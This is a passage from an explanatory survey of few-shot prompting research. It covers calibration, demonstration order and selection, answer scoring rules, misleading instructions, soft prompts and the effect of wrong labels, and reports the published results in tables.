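Finding the best cut-off takes labelled examples that a few-shot user doesn't have. Zhao and colleagues instead estimated the shift by keeping the demonstrations in the prompt, putting "N/A" where the review should go, and reading off the probabilities. With one prompt containing two demonstrations, GPT-3 assigned a 61.8% probability to "N/A" being positive.

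Their method, contextual calibration, starts from a standard correction, q = softmax(Wp + b), where p is the list of label probabilities. W and b normally have to be fitted to labelled data. Zhao and colleagues set b to zero and made W divide each label's probability by its probability for the empty input:

score(y) = P(y | demonstrations, input) / P(y | demonstrations, empty input)

The label with the highest score becomes the prediction. The empty-input probability is an average over three placeholder inputs: "N/A", a mask symbol and no text. The example below uses invented numbers, with the scores divided by their total so that they add up to one.

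| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Empty input | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Real review | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Real divided by empty | 0.875 | 1.5 |
| Share of the total, 2.375 | 0.37 | 0.63 |

The model classifies the review as positive before the correction and negative after it. It gave "positive" a probability of 0.8 with an empty input and 0.7 with the review, so the review was evidence for "negative". With two labels, the division amounts to moving the cut-off for "positive" from 0.5 to the empty-input probability, here 0.8.

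The next table gives the average accuracy of the full GPT-3 over five random sets of four demonstrations, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Task | Uncorrected | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| AGNews (four news topics) | 61.0 (10.9) | 85.9 (1.3) |
| TREC (six question types) | 60.2 (7.6) | 69.7 (1.4) |
| CB (inference) | 45.2 (19.4) | 60.7 (6.7) |
| RTE (inference) | 58.7 (11.9) | 60.4 (8.1) |
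| SST-2 (film reviews) | 93.6 (3.3) | 94.3 (1.0) |
| LAMA (facts) | 62.0 (2.4) | 61.8 (2.9) |

Calibration produced large gains where the uncorrected scores were poor and unstable, and almost none elsewhere. On AGNews, it came close to the best possible correction of this type, which Zhao and colleagues found using labelled validation data. The exact stand-in wasn't critical. In one test on film reviews, using a random string of letters as the stand-in raised accuracy from 66.5% to 79.3%, about as much as using the usual three together.

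The method assumes that an empty input should get equal probabilities for all labels. That suits test sets with equal numbers of each label, like SST-2 and AGNews. But in a real mailbox, where perhaps one message in 50 is a complaint, the model should lean towards "not a complaint", and removing that lean could make its answers worse.

Calibration also doesn't remove the effect of order. When Lu and colleagues applied it to the largest GPT-2 with two demonstrations, average accuracy rose a lot, but the differences between prompts remained large, so a constant shift can't be the whole explanation.

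### Picking an order without labels

In Lu and colleagues' tests, most of the example orders that failed made the model give nearly every input the same label. This suggested a way to find bad orders without knowing any correct answers.

1. Put the demonstrations in every possible order, giving 24 candidate prompts for four demonstrations.
2. Have the model continue each prompt, so that it writes new examples in the same style. Throw away the labels it writes, which may be wrong, and pool the texts.
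3. Use each candidate prompt to label all the pooled texts.
4. Keep the four prompts whose labels are most evenly spread.

The measure of spread is entropy. Lu and colleagues called it global entropy when computed over the labels a prompt assigns:

GlobalE = − Σ p(v) log p(v)

Here p(v) is the share of the texts that get label v, and the sum runs over all labels. If the model labels ten invented reviews all positive under a given prompt, the entropy is 0. Nine positive and one negative give 0.33, and an even split gives 0.69, the maximum for two labels. A variant called local entropy computes the same sum from the model's probabilities for each text and averages the results over all texts, which penalises prompts that make the model overconfident.

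Choosing the order of examples by global entropy raised accuracy by a relative 13% across 11 classification datasets, and local entropy gave a 9.6% gain. With the 0.8-billion-parameter GPT-2, average accuracy on film reviews rose from 74.5% to 84.8%. The four best orders, picked with labelled data, gave 88.9%. Holding back two of the four demonstrations as a small test set for choosing the order gave only 75.1%. The full GPT-3 gained five points on Subj and nothing on film reviews, and lost about a point on five-way sentiment.

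Entropy doesn't measure whether the labels are right, so a prompt that made the model assign labels by coin toss would score almost perfectly. The method works because prompts usually fail by producing one-sided answers. Like calibration, it is better suited to tasks with balanced labels.

### Wordings that compete for probability

Even with no demonstrations in the prompt, the wording of the options can change a language model's answer to a multiple-choice question. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water, with the options "coffee cup", "whirlpool bath", "cup" and "puddle". A person picks the whirlpool bath. A language model spreads its probability over every possible string, and much of it goes to "bathtub", a good answer that isn't an option. This leaves little for "whirlpool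 bath", so "puddle" can get a higher probability. Similarly, GPT-3 gives "USA" a higher probability than "Canada" as the most populous country in North America, but gives "U.S. of A." a lower one.

Their correction asks how much more likely the question makes an answer, compared with how likely the answer was anyway:

PMI_DC(x, y) = log [ P(y | x) / P(y | x_domain) ]

The name stands for domain-conditional pointwise mutual information. Here x is the question, y is an option and x_domain is a short text that indicates the kind of answer expected but leaves out the question. For one set of common-sense questions it was "? the answer is:". Suppose "puddle" has a probability of 0.0005 after the question and 0.00001 after the short text, while "whirlpool bath" has 0.0002 and 0.000001 (again invented numbers). "Puddle" is the more probable answer after the question, but the question makes it only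 50 times likelier, compared with 200 times for "whirlpool bath".

The formula closely resembles the ratio that Brown and colleagues had used for three of GPT-3's datasets. It is also related to contextual calibration, since both divide by the probability the model gives an answer without the input. Calibration needs a fixed set of labels, but the mutual-information score also works when every question has its own options.

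Holtzman and colleagues compared scoring rules on 16 tests with all sizes of GPT-2 and GPT-3, without demonstrations. Depending on the model's size, their rule came first or tied for first on 62.5% to 87% of the tests. These are some of the results for the full GPT-3:

| Test | Highest probability | Log-probability averaged per token | PMI_DC |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (science questions) | 33.2 | 43.8 | 58.0 |
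| CommonsenseQA | 61.0 | 57.4 | 66.7 |
| COPA (causes and effects) | 85.2 | 82.8 | 89.2 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 73.5 | 67.0 | 63.3 |
| HellaSwag (continuing a passage) | 57.6 | 77.2 | 53.5 |

The choice of scoring rule changes the score by up to 25 points with the same model, questions and prompt, and no rule is best on every benchmark. The wrong continuations in HellaSwag are often strange sentences, so a rule that adjusts for how likely a sentence is by itself removes useful information. The right answers in ARC-Easy are often stock phrases, which plain probability favours.

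To test whether competition was the cause, Holtzman and colleagues reversed COPA. In the original, the model compares two endings for "The bar closed because". In the reversed version, it compares how likely "the bar closed" is after "It was 3 AM so" and after "It was crowded so". The model now always scores the same string, so different wordings can't compete. This worked as intended on that one question. As endings, "it was 3 AM" and "it was 3:30AM" had log-probabilities of about −16 and −20, but when they came first, "the bar closed" had a log-probability of about −12 after either one.

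Holtzman and colleagues concluded that competition was the main reason the older rules scored lower. The accuracies over the whole dataset support this less clearly. Reversing the questions changed the plain-probability score by between −1.6 and +4.0 points across the eight model sizes. For the full GPT-3, it fell from 85.2% to 83.6%, well below the 89.2% that the new rule reached on the original questions. They attributed the shortfall to the less natural phrasing of the reversed sentences. That may be right, but if so, the test can't show how much of the gain comes from removing competition.

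A later paper, *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023), showed that competition between wordings of the same answer cannot change the prediction if the probability outside the listed options is smaller than the gap between the top two. Suppose the two most probable options have 0.50 and 0.20, a third has 0.05, and all other strings together have 0.25. Even if every one of those strings were another wording of the second option, its total would be only 0.45. Steering a model to put more probability on the listed options can therefore make competition harmless, but it doesn't always improve accuracy.

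### Choosing demonstrations for each input

These corrections leave the demonstrations unchanged. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *What Makes Good In-Context Examples for GPT-3?*, chose new ones for every question. They used RoBERTa-large to turn the test question and each labelled training question into vectors, then put the training questions with the closest vectors into the prompt. On 100 questions from Natural Questions, GPT-3 got 46.0% right with the ten closest examples and 31.0% with the ten farthest.

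On the full test, GPT-3 scored 41.6% with 64 similar examples and 28.6% with 64 random ones. The higher score was five points above the best fine-tuned closed-book model and within three points of the fine-tuned system that could search documents.

Two examples suggest different reasons why similar questions worked better as demonstrations than random ones. With random demonstrations, GPT-3 said the Dewey decimal system came from "the library of Congress". It correctly named Melvil Dewey when given similar questions, including one about where the formula for the area of a circle came from (Archimedes). Those demonstrations showed what kind of answer to give. When asked which city Zeus was the patron god of, GPT-3 answered Athens with random demonstrations, but gave the expected answer, Olympia, when one demonstration mentioned the statue of Zeus at Olympia. That demonstration came close to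 supplying the answer. This may happen often, because copying the answer to the closest training question was correct 24.0% of the time.

The method also uses many more labelled examples than the term "few-shot" suggests. The pool for Natural Questions held 79,000 labelled questions, and accuracy rose as the pool grew.

Order made little difference in this study, where five orders of the similar examples scored between 41.6% and 42.8%. Lu and colleagues noted that they had reached the opposite conclusion. This study used 64 demonstrations with open answers on the full GPT-3, while theirs mostly used four demonstrations with two to six labels on smaller models. A bias towards recent labels can distort results much more when there are only two labels.

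Recent selection methods start from weaknesses of similarity. Similar examples often repeat one another, and Kweon, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Topic Coverage-based Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning*, tried to avoid this. A small network predicts which topics a question involves, and the program picks examples that cover those topics one after another, giving priority to topics on which the model does badly without help. For a question about what to call organisms that mainly eat plants, it picked one example about carnivores, one about herbivores and one about omnivores. On MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, five demonstrations gave these accuracies:

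| Model | No examples | Random | Similar | Covering topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 61.7 | 64.2 | 70.3 | 72.4 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 53.7 | 59.5 | 66.8 | 69.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 70.3 | 71.0 | 74.3 | 78.6 |

In tests by Kweon and colleagues, similar examples beat random ones by 3 to 7 points, and topic coverage added another 2 to 4. At the time, the Claude and Gemini models did not give users the probabilities of their answers, which contextual calibration and the mutual-information score require. Users can still choose examples without them.

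Zhang, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Select In-Context Demonstration Preferred by Large Language Model*, argued that an example's similarity to the question is only a proxy for how much it helps the model. They put each candidate example in the prompt and recorded the probability the model then assigned to the right answer. Most candidates didn't help with most questions. They trained a selector to prefer the candidates that raised this probability, and on three datasets it beat an off-the-shelf similarity search by more than five points.

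In *Easier to Judge than to Find*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) draw random sets of examples instead of searching for the best ones. Each set has one example per label, and a small trained classifier predicts whether the model will answer the question correctly with it. The program uses the set if the prediction is favourable and otherwise draws another, up to a limit. Averaged over five classification datasets, accuracy rose from 73.3% with unscreened random examples to 77.6% for Llama 3 8B, and from 77.8% to 82.9% for Qwen 2.5 7B. Choosing examples that share words with the question gave 74.8% and 80.5%.

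Each of these methods freezes the language model and trains a smaller helper on labelled data. This brings back the labelled examples and the training run that prompting had removed, though with fewer resources. Wang and colleagues' helpers took an average of under seven minutes per dataset to train.

### What a single score measures now

To sort questions by difficulty, Wang and colleagues ran each test question with 1,000 random sets of demonstrations. The model got most questions right nearly every time or wrong nearly every time. For the rest, the answer depended on which demonstrations the model saw, and it was right between about a fifth and a half of the time. With Llama 3 8B, these variable questions made up 28% of the set for question types, 18% for five-way sentiment, 11% for inference, 7% for news topics and under 1% for two-way classification of film reviews.

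Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters*, measured the effects of demonstration order and choice separately on 15 models, from 0.5 to 27 billion parameters plus GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model. They scored every combination of ten demonstration sets and ten orders on the same 500 questions. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy in points.

| Model | Changing the order | Changing the examples |
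|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5 nano | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| Average of all models and datasets | 2.0 | 2.3 |

These are much smaller than the roughly 10 points that small GPT-3 models showed in 2021, although Li and colleagues also used more demonstrations, with the same number for each label, which would reduce the majority-label bias. With a standard deviation of 2 points, the best and worst of ten orders still typically differ by about 6 points. Larger models were generally steadier, but GPT-5 nano was among the more sensitive to order. Results varied more for classification than for arithmetic word problems (2.7 points for news topics, 1.4 for word problems). Neither this comparison nor those of Kweon and Wang included a full-size frontier model, so the figures describe small and medium models.

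The template can matter more than the order. When Holtzman and colleagues ran the full GPT-3 on film reviews with Zhao's 15 formats and no demonstrations, accuracy averaged 72.5% with a standard deviation of 15.7 points. Lu and colleagues found that, with four demonstrations, changing only the answer words from "positive" and "negative" to "good" and "bad" lowered average accuracy from 66.8% to 54.5% on the largest GPT-2 but raised it from 61.0% to 68.3% on the second-smallest. Wording still affects recent models, as the 2026 test with paraphrased wrong options showed.

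A score from one prompt is therefore one sample from the range of scores a model can get. In Zhao and colleagues' runs on the inference dataset CB, the full GPT-3 averaged 45.2% with a standard deviation of 19.4. Two careful researchers, each using one set of demonstrations, could easily have reported 26% and 65% for the same model and reached opposite conclusions about whether it can do inference. A low score from one prompt is weak evidence that the model lacks an ability, as the film reviews with the misplaced cut-off show, and a high score is also weak evidence if someone chose the prompt because it scored well.

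Prompting results are easier to interpret when they include the exact prompts, the scoring rule, and the average and spread of scores over several templates, sets of demonstrations and orders. A fair comparison of two models requires the same collection of prompts for both or a separate prompt search for each. A prompt tuned on one model puts the other at a disadvantage, since good orders don't carry over between models. Good orders don't carry over between tasks either. When Li and colleagues used the best order for one set of mathematics problems on another set, it did no better than a random order.

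People with labelled data can find a good order by testing a small number of them. For classification, trying 16 to 32 orders on a development set recovered over 98% of the best order's accuracy, and about 250 labelled examples were enough to choose well. Under Perez and colleagues' distinction, this is tuned rather than true few-shot learning.

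## Misleading instructions: a test of whether models use what a prompt says

The experiments on GPT-3 showed that a prompt's wording can change a model's accuracy by tens of percentage points, but they did not show whether the meaning of the wording matters. If models use a prompt as an instruction, a description of the task should work much better than an irrelevant sentence, such as one about soup stock.

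In *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, Webson and Pavlick (2021) tested an assumption many researchers held at the time, that a prompt helps a model learn a task in the way an instruction helps a person. To show why the idea was attractive, they imagined someone who reads two sentences, one reporting that a search of Iraq has not yet found weapons of mass destruction and the other that it has. This person must answer 0 or 1 and is rewarded for being right. Working out what earns the reward would take many attempts, and a model in ordinary fine-tuning is in much the same position. But someone who is also asked whether the second sentence is definitely correct given the first can answer straight away. If prompts help models in the same way, a model should learn faster with a good instruction than with a misleading one, an irrelevant one or none.

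### Five classes of template

The task was natural language inference, mostly on RTE, where the answer to each pair of texts is yes or no. One reason for choosing it was that T0, a version of T5 trained further on more than 60 datasets phrased as prompts, had no inference datasets in that further training. In the templates below, [P] is the first text and [H] is the second.

| Class | What the words describe | Example |
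|---|---|---|
| Instructive | inference | [P] Are we justified in saying that "[H]"? |
| Moderately misleading | a related task | [P] Can that be paraphrased as: "[H]"? |
| Extremely misleading | an unrelated task | [P] is the sentiment positive? [H] |
| Irrelevant | no task | [P] If bonito flakes boil more than a few seconds the stock becomes too strong. "[H]"? |
| Empty | nothing | [P] [H] |

Webson and Pavlick wrote more than 30 templates and 13 sets of answer words, for over 390 prompts. They settled the wording before the evaluation so that they couldn't keep only the templates that suited their argument. The models ranged from ALBERT, with 235 million parameters, through several sizes of T5 and T0 to GPT-3, with 175 billion. Each model got between 0 and 256 labelled examples. GPT-3 received 16 as demonstrations, and the researchers fine-tuned the other models through the template, much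 as PET does but without the unlabelled texts. They drew the examples four times and used the same draws for every template.

### Irrelevant templates worked as well as instructive ones

The table marks the classes that did significantly worse than instructive templates when the answer words were "yes" and "no". A dash means the difference was not significant.

| Model | Labelled examples | Moderately misleading | Extremely misleading | Irrelevant | Empty |
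|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT | 4 to 256 | worse | – | – | worse |
| T5, 770 million | 4 to 256 | – | – | – | – |
| T5, 3 billion | 4 to 256 | worse | – | – | worse |
| T0, 3 billion | 4 to 256 | – | worse | – | worse |
| T5, 11 billion | 16 | worse | worse | – | worse |
| T0, 11 billion | 16 | – | worse | – | worse |
| T0++, 11 billion | 16 | worse | – | – | worse |
| GPT-3 | 16 | – | – | – | worse |
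| T0, 3 billion | 0 | – | – | – | worse |
| T0, 11 billion | 0 | – | worse | worse | worse |
| T0++, 11 billion | 0 | worse | worse | worse | worse |

When given any labelled examples, no model learned significantly faster from a relevant instruction than from an irrelevant sentence about soup stock. The lack of a significant difference doesn't prove the two were equal, but the gaps were also very small. Misleading templates gave no consistent pattern. ALBERT did better with wildly wrong instructions than with slightly wrong ones, and T0 did the opposite. GPT-3 did about equally well with every kind of template except empty ones.

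Empty templates did far worse than the others in nearly every model, though ALBERT could learn almost as fast without words if the blank stood between the two texts. Similarly, RoBERTa lost 14 points on RTE when Logan and colleagues removed the template's words. Even an irrelevant sentence must therefore help somehow, perhaps through its punctuation. The soup-stock template still puts the second text in quotation marks followed by a question mark, which hints that the answer is yes or no. Webson and Pavlick found that punctuation made a large difference with irrelevant templates but seemed to matter less with instructive ones.

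With no examples, every model except the T0 family scored only slightly above chance, so those runs reveal little about instructions. T0++, which had trained on more datasets than the other versions of T0, got 78% of RTE right with the template "Are we justified in saying". It also got 78% when the template asked whether the text was grammatically correct. All the sentences in RTE are grammatical, so a model that followed this instruction would always answer "yes" and score 52.7%, the share of pairs for which "yes" is correct. T0++ was evidently doing inference whatever the template asked for. It also scored 72% when the template was a complaint about Middle English inflections, which the researchers found hard to imagine a person doing.

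### Answer words outweighed the instruction

The researchers then fixed the template and changed the answer words. Swapping "yes" and "no", so that "no" meant the second text follows from the first, lowered ALBERT's median accuracy by 22.2 points with its best instructive template and 32 examples. Replacing the instruction with an irrelevant or misleading sentence made far less difference.

Arbitrary answer words also hurt performance, as random ones had with PET. An instructive template with "cat" and "dog" as the answers often did much worse than a misleading template with "yes" and "no", such as one asking whether the paragraph starts with "the". Many models with arbitrary answer words hadn't reached 60% accuracy after 64 examples. Webson and Pavlick contrasted this with an experiment in which adults, given no verbal instructions, learned an equally arbitrary rule to 60% accuracy in 18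 trials.

The result is partly in the models' favour, because a model that learns more slowly when "no" means yes is sensitive to the meaning of "no". But the models were too sensitive, since they also learned much more slowly with "agree" and "disagree", or "good" and "bad", than with "yes" and "no", and needed 256 examples to close the gap. Adding a hint such as "True or false?" to the template often made things worse.

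### Competence, compliance and a third possibility

A person can understand an instruction perfectly and still score the same with it as with a bad one, either because the task is too hard for them (a lack of competence) or because they ignore the instruction (a lack of compliance). Webson and Pavlick considered both explanations.

Models that score near chance without examples may be unable to do the task, so the researchers relied mainly on runs with examples, where accuracy was good. The models might also be exploiting shortcuts in the dataset instead of doing inference, in which case a description of inference wouldn't help them. However, they did reasonably well on HANS, a dataset designed to catch such shortcuts. The researchers acknowledged that this doesn't settle how far an inference test can measure understanding.

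The models did not simply ignore their prompts, because empty templates and some of the misleading ones did much worse than others. Perhaps the models used the prompt a little but learned shortcuts in the examples more easily. Shortcuts alone can't explain the gaps, though, since every template came with the same examples. The template and the examples must interact in some way, which the researchers did not identify.

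The few-shot runs can't rule out another explanation, that models ignore the instruction because the labelled examples are also evidence about the task. Someone asked whether a sentence is grammatical, then shown 32 answers that only make sense as judgements about inference, would be right to drop the instruction. The table partly supports this. T0++ separated all five classes with no examples, but with 16 it no longer separated instructive templates from irrelevant or extremely misleading ones. If this explanation is right, the zero-shot runs are the better test of whether a model uses an instruction, and there the 78% for the grammar question is the strongest evidence against T0++.

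### The same test with people

The argument also depended on a guess about how people behave, which Webson, Loo and colleagues later checked in *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* (2023). They gave each participant on a crowdsourcing site one test question, with no examples. After removing people who had rushed, they had answers from 504 participants. For misleading instructions, they chose pairs of texts for which following the instruction and judging inference require opposite answers. For example, one passage explains that a male rabbit is a buck and a female is a doe, and the second text calls a female rabbit a buck. The answer is yes if the question is whether the texts share many words, but no if it is whether the second follows from the first.

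People mostly followed misleading instructions, so they scored badly on inference. T0++ and Flan-T5, both trained on instructions, mostly did inference anyway, as did GPT-3.5 to a lesser extent. GPT-4 behaved more like people, but its behaviour varied a lot between instructions. When the instruction asked whether the two texts had the same meaning, people scored 0% on inference, while T0++ and GPT-4 both scored 100%.

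The original guess about irrelevant instructions was wrong. People did inference by default and did it well, scoring 79% when given the complaint about Middle English, compared with 83% for T0++ and 75% for GPT-4. The researchers had picked easy examples, so these scores aren't comparable with the 72% from 2021, but they do remove the main reason to be suspicious of that figure. Webson and colleagues concluded that doing the task despite an irrelevant prompt is probably a strength of the models.

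A small pilot with students supports the point about examples. One participant was told to judge paraphrases but received feedback for an inference task. The student soon worked out the true task and noticed that the second text didn't need to cover all the details of the first. Of the participants given a grammar instruction, one worked out the task and another stayed confused.

The 2021 experiment therefore supports a narrower conclusion than its title suggests. Good performance with irrelevant text is not evidence that a model fails to use instructions, and good performance with misleading text after many examples is only weak evidence. A model does differ from people, however, if it does the familiar task when the instruction clearly asks for a different one and no examples are given.

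### Soft prompts that read as something else

Soft prompts raise a related problem because their trained vectors have no wording to check. Lester and colleagues had tried to interpret each vector by looking at the real words closest to it, but *Prompt Waywardness* (Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) showed that those words can be almost anything.

They trained soft prompts for GPT-2 with an extra term in the quantity that training minimises:

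ℓ′(p) = ℓ(p) + γ · ‖p − E(t)‖² / L

Here ℓ(p) is the error on the task with soft prompt p, t is a text of L tokens that the researchers chose in advance, and E(t) is the list of their embeddings. The second term is the average squared distance between the prompt and those embeddings, and γ, usually 0.01, sets how much that distance counts. To read the finished prompt, the researchers replaced each vector with the token whose embedding was closest.

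They used 62 texts unrelated to the five classification tasks. About half were instructions for other tasks, and the rest were random sentences from a large collection. The table compares accuracy with and without the extra term. Its last column gives the word overlap between the prompt as read and the chosen text.

| Task | Ordinary soft prompt | Soft prompt that reads as an unrelated text | Overlap with the text |
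|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, two-way | 92.4 | 91.9 | 98.1 |
| Film reviews, five-way | 50.3 | 49.3 | 94.2 |
| News topics | 88.1 | 87.3 | 97.4 |
| Subjective or objective | 90.5 | 89.2 | 95.9 |
| Question types | 88.0 | 86.0 | 86.1 |

One prompt that classified news topics with 89.2% accuracy read, word for word, as an instruction to draw a conclusion from two facts. Another that sorted film reviews into five grades read as a line of computer code. Prompts that read as a true description of the task did no better than those that read as irrelevant text. Making a prompt read as a chosen text was easier with larger versions of GPT-2. On film reviews, this requirement lowered accuracy by 1.2% with the smallest model and 0.2% with the largest. The method worked badly only when the chosen text was very short, about four tokens.

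Khashabi and colleagues attributed this to the geometry of embeddings. Each token has one embedding, but infinitely many vectors lie closer to it than to any other token's. A soft prompt's vectors can vary within these regions and still be read as the same tokens, and the model's many layers can turn small variations into large differences in output. A company could therefore show its customers a harmless reading of a soft prompt that does something else, such as ranking job applicants unfairly.

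The finding concerns how people interpret soft prompts. It is weak evidence about prompts made of words, because with a soft prompt the model receives only vectors near the words. But it shows that a sensible reading is not enough to argue that a prompt works through its meaning, since people can attach such a reading after the fact.

### Instructions that go against habit

Researchers have since repeated the misleading-instruction test on newer models, usually with no examples in the prompt. Large models now follow such instructions much more often, while small ones still tend to do the familiar task.

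The closest successor is Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*. They gave five sizes of Qwen3.5, an open model trained to follow instructions, a normal instruction and a contrary one for the same input. The contrary instructions were to pick a wrong option, report the opposite sentiment, or return twice the answer to a sum. They counted only questions that a model got right under the normal instruction, which controls for whether it could do the task. The table gives the percentage of these questions for which the model still gave the usual answer under the contrary instruction.

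| Parameters | Reading questions: pick a wrong option | Film reviews: report the opposite | Word problems: double the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 95.7 | 93.6 | 60.7 |
| 2 billion | 98.0 | 84.1 | 21.5 |
| 4 billion | 80.7 | 36.8 | 19.9 |
| 9 billion | 25.1 | 49.9 | 5.2 |
| 27 billion | 4.2 | 8.6 | 17.7 |

The smallest model behaved much as T0++ did in 2021, and the largest followed the contrary instructions most of the time. The top two figures for word problems rest on very few questions, because the small models could solve hardly any. Wording still mattered for the mid-sized models. On sentences from financial news, the 9-billion-parameter model almost always followed one phrasing of the contrary instruction and usually did not follow another. The models had to answer without first writing out their reasoning, so some failures may come from the difficulty of finding the right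 answer and reversing it in one step.

Reasoning does seem to help models follow instructions that go against habits they acquired in training. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse IFEval*, wrote 1,012 questions to test this kind of instruction. A model might have to write code without comments, make a set number of spelling mistakes, or get exactly half of some easy questions wrong. OpenAI's o3 scored highest on the English version, with 75.7%, followed closely by o3-mini and GPT-5, and the lowest score was 30.4%. Qwen3 235B scored 54.2% when it reasoned before answering and 40.3% when it didn't. Without reasoning, it ranked fifth on IFEval, a standard test of ordinary instructions, but fifteenth on this one. These models are now more than a year old.

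For the strongest current models, the difficulty is now in long tasks with side conditions. *MultiVerse* (Yang, Gun and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models, including GPT-6 Astra, as agents using simulated versions of services such as Gmail and Slack. Some tasks came with instructions that depart from a model's usual behaviour, such as a required order of actions or an unusual report format. In those tasks, 30.6% of the failed attempts reached the right outcome but broke an instruction about how to get there. The task writers designed the instructions to make a strong model fail, so this figure doesn't estimate how often agents disobey in ordinary use. It does show that far more capable systems can still complete a task without following its instructions.

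### Irrelevant and conflicting text now

Irrelevant prompts still work too, sometimes better than relevant ones. Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Prompts*, had a model write prompts that avoid any word connected with the task, kept the ones that scored best on labelled questions, and had the model vary them. With Qwen3.5 27B, the resulting prompts averaged 73.2% over seven sets of questions. PromptWizard, which searches for prompts that describe the task, averaged 68.0%, and the best general-purpose prompt averaged 60.1%. On a set of graduate-level science questions, strings that were mostly gibberish did as well as readable irrelevant prompts.

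A model can answer despite an irrelevant prompt because the questions themselves make the task clear, as they did for the people who ignored the remark about Middle English. But a model that ignored the prompt wouldn't improve, so irrelevant text must change something about how the model answers. The effect is mostly specific to one model and one kind of question. A prompt that Batorski and colleagues had found for medical questions scored 14.2% on school mathematics, while one found for mathematics scored 89.7% with the same model.

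The same study contains good evidence that larger models use the meaning of an instruction. When told always to answer with a prime number, whatever the question, the 27-billion-parameter model did so 65.7% of the time and the 0.8-billion-parameter model 13.4%. With prompts designed to produce prime numbers without mentioning them, both models answered with one about 15% of the time.

Models can also fail in the opposite way, by following instructions that don't apply. *KCIF* (2024) added instructions such as "increase the answer by one if it is a number" to questions whose answers were words. The models should have left the answers unchanged, but most of these additions lowered the accuracy of the frontier models of the time by 10% to 15%. *The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026) reports that larger models are less robust to distracting instructions.

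When two instructions conflict and neither has priority, a model can recognise the conflict without mentioning it. Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Arbitration*, told five small and medium-sized models to take two opposite roles at once, such as risk-seeking and risk-averse. When asked directly whether the roles were compatible, the models raised the conflict in 96% of answers. When given a task, such as advising on a bet, they did not mention the conflict in half of their answers, and in 45% they simply followed one role.

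Wording mattered here as well, but mainly when it changed how the prompt presented the roles. Lee and colleagues compared how often the models took one side, compromised or kept the two roles apart under different prompts, scoring the difference from 0 (identical patterns) to 1 (no overlap). Paraphrases of a single sentence differed by 0.032 on average. Changing whether the prompt presented the roles as one combined person, two people or a blend of traits made a difference of 0.283, almost nine times as much.

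## Wrong labels: a test of what models take from examples

The examples in a few-shot prompt can mislead a model, just as the instruction can. Researchers have used misleading examples to investigate a question that Brown and colleagues left open, whether a model learns a task from its demonstrations or only recognises one it learned in pre-training. Changing the labels in the demonstrations should affect scores differently in the two cases.

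| Labels in the demonstrations | If the model only recognises the task | If the model only learns from the pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | good | good |
| Random | good | guessing |
| Reversed, so that "negative" marks a positive review | good | far below guessing |
| Meaningless, such as "foo" and "bar" | guessing | good |

In the first three rows, the right answer is the true label. In the last row, it is whichever symbol the demonstrations pair with that kind of input.

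### Random labels cost little

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, replaced correct labels with random ones in six models, from a GPT-2 with 774 million parameters up to GPT-3. One of the six, MetaICL, is that same GPT-2 after further training on many labelled datasets laid out as demonstrations. The researchers scored each model's answers in two ways:

- **Direct:** choose the label y with the highest P(y | demonstrations, x), where x is the new input.
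- **Channel:** choose the label y with the highest P(x | demonstrations, y), which asks which label makes the input text most probable.

The study tested 12 combinations of model and scoring method on 26 datasets, 16 for classification and 10 for multiple choice. Because of the cost of running them, GPT-3 and the next-largest model were tested on only six datasets. Each prompt contained 16 demonstrations and no description of the task.

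Scores fell by 0 to 5 points when labels were drawn at random from the task's own label set, with an average loss of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. MetaICL lost less than one point. The number of demonstrations made little difference, and scores hardly rose after the first eight, whether the labels were right or random.

About half of the random labels in a two-way task are correct by chance, so Min and colleagues also tried making every label wrong. In classification, MetaICL kept 92% of its gain from demonstrations, while GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, lost nearly 10 points but still did better than with no demonstrations. Results on single datasets could differ a lot from the average. On sentences from financial news, GPT-J lost almost 14 points even when the labels were only random.

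The small losses are less impressive because, with direct scoring, three of the models did no better than guessing on many of the classification datasets even when the labels were correct. Wrong labels can't much lower a score that is already at chance.

### Four parts of a demonstration

If the pairing of inputs with labels matters so little, something else in the demonstrations must produce the gain. Min and colleagues distinguished four parts of a demonstration and disrupted each in turn, in experiments with MetaICL and GPT-J. The table shows a demonstration from the financial news dataset, where the possible labels are positive, neutral and negative.

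| Part disrupted | Demonstration | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | "Panostaja did not disclose the purchase price." neutral | – |
| Pairing of input and label | the same sentence, negative | 0 to 5 points |
| Kind of input text | "Colour-printed lithograph. Very good condition." neutral | a further 3 to 16 points |
| Set of labels | the same financial sentence, "wave" | a further 5 to 16 points with direct scoring, 0 to 2 with channel scoring |
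| Format | sentences without labels, or labels without sentences | all or nearly all of the gain from demonstrations |

The losses in the third and fourth rows are in addition to the loss from random labels, because those demonstrations also had random pairings. MetaICL with direct scoring was an exception in the third row, where unrelated text hardly reduced its performance.

The set of labels matters more for direct scoring because the model has to produce a label and the demonstrations show which ones are available, whereas in channel scoring the label is already in the prompt. The format of the demonstrations also mattered, even when their contents were nearly useless. MetaICL kept 95% of its gain in classification when the demonstrations were random news sentences with random labels from the right set. Performance was significantly worse when the sentences were removed and only the labels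 were left.

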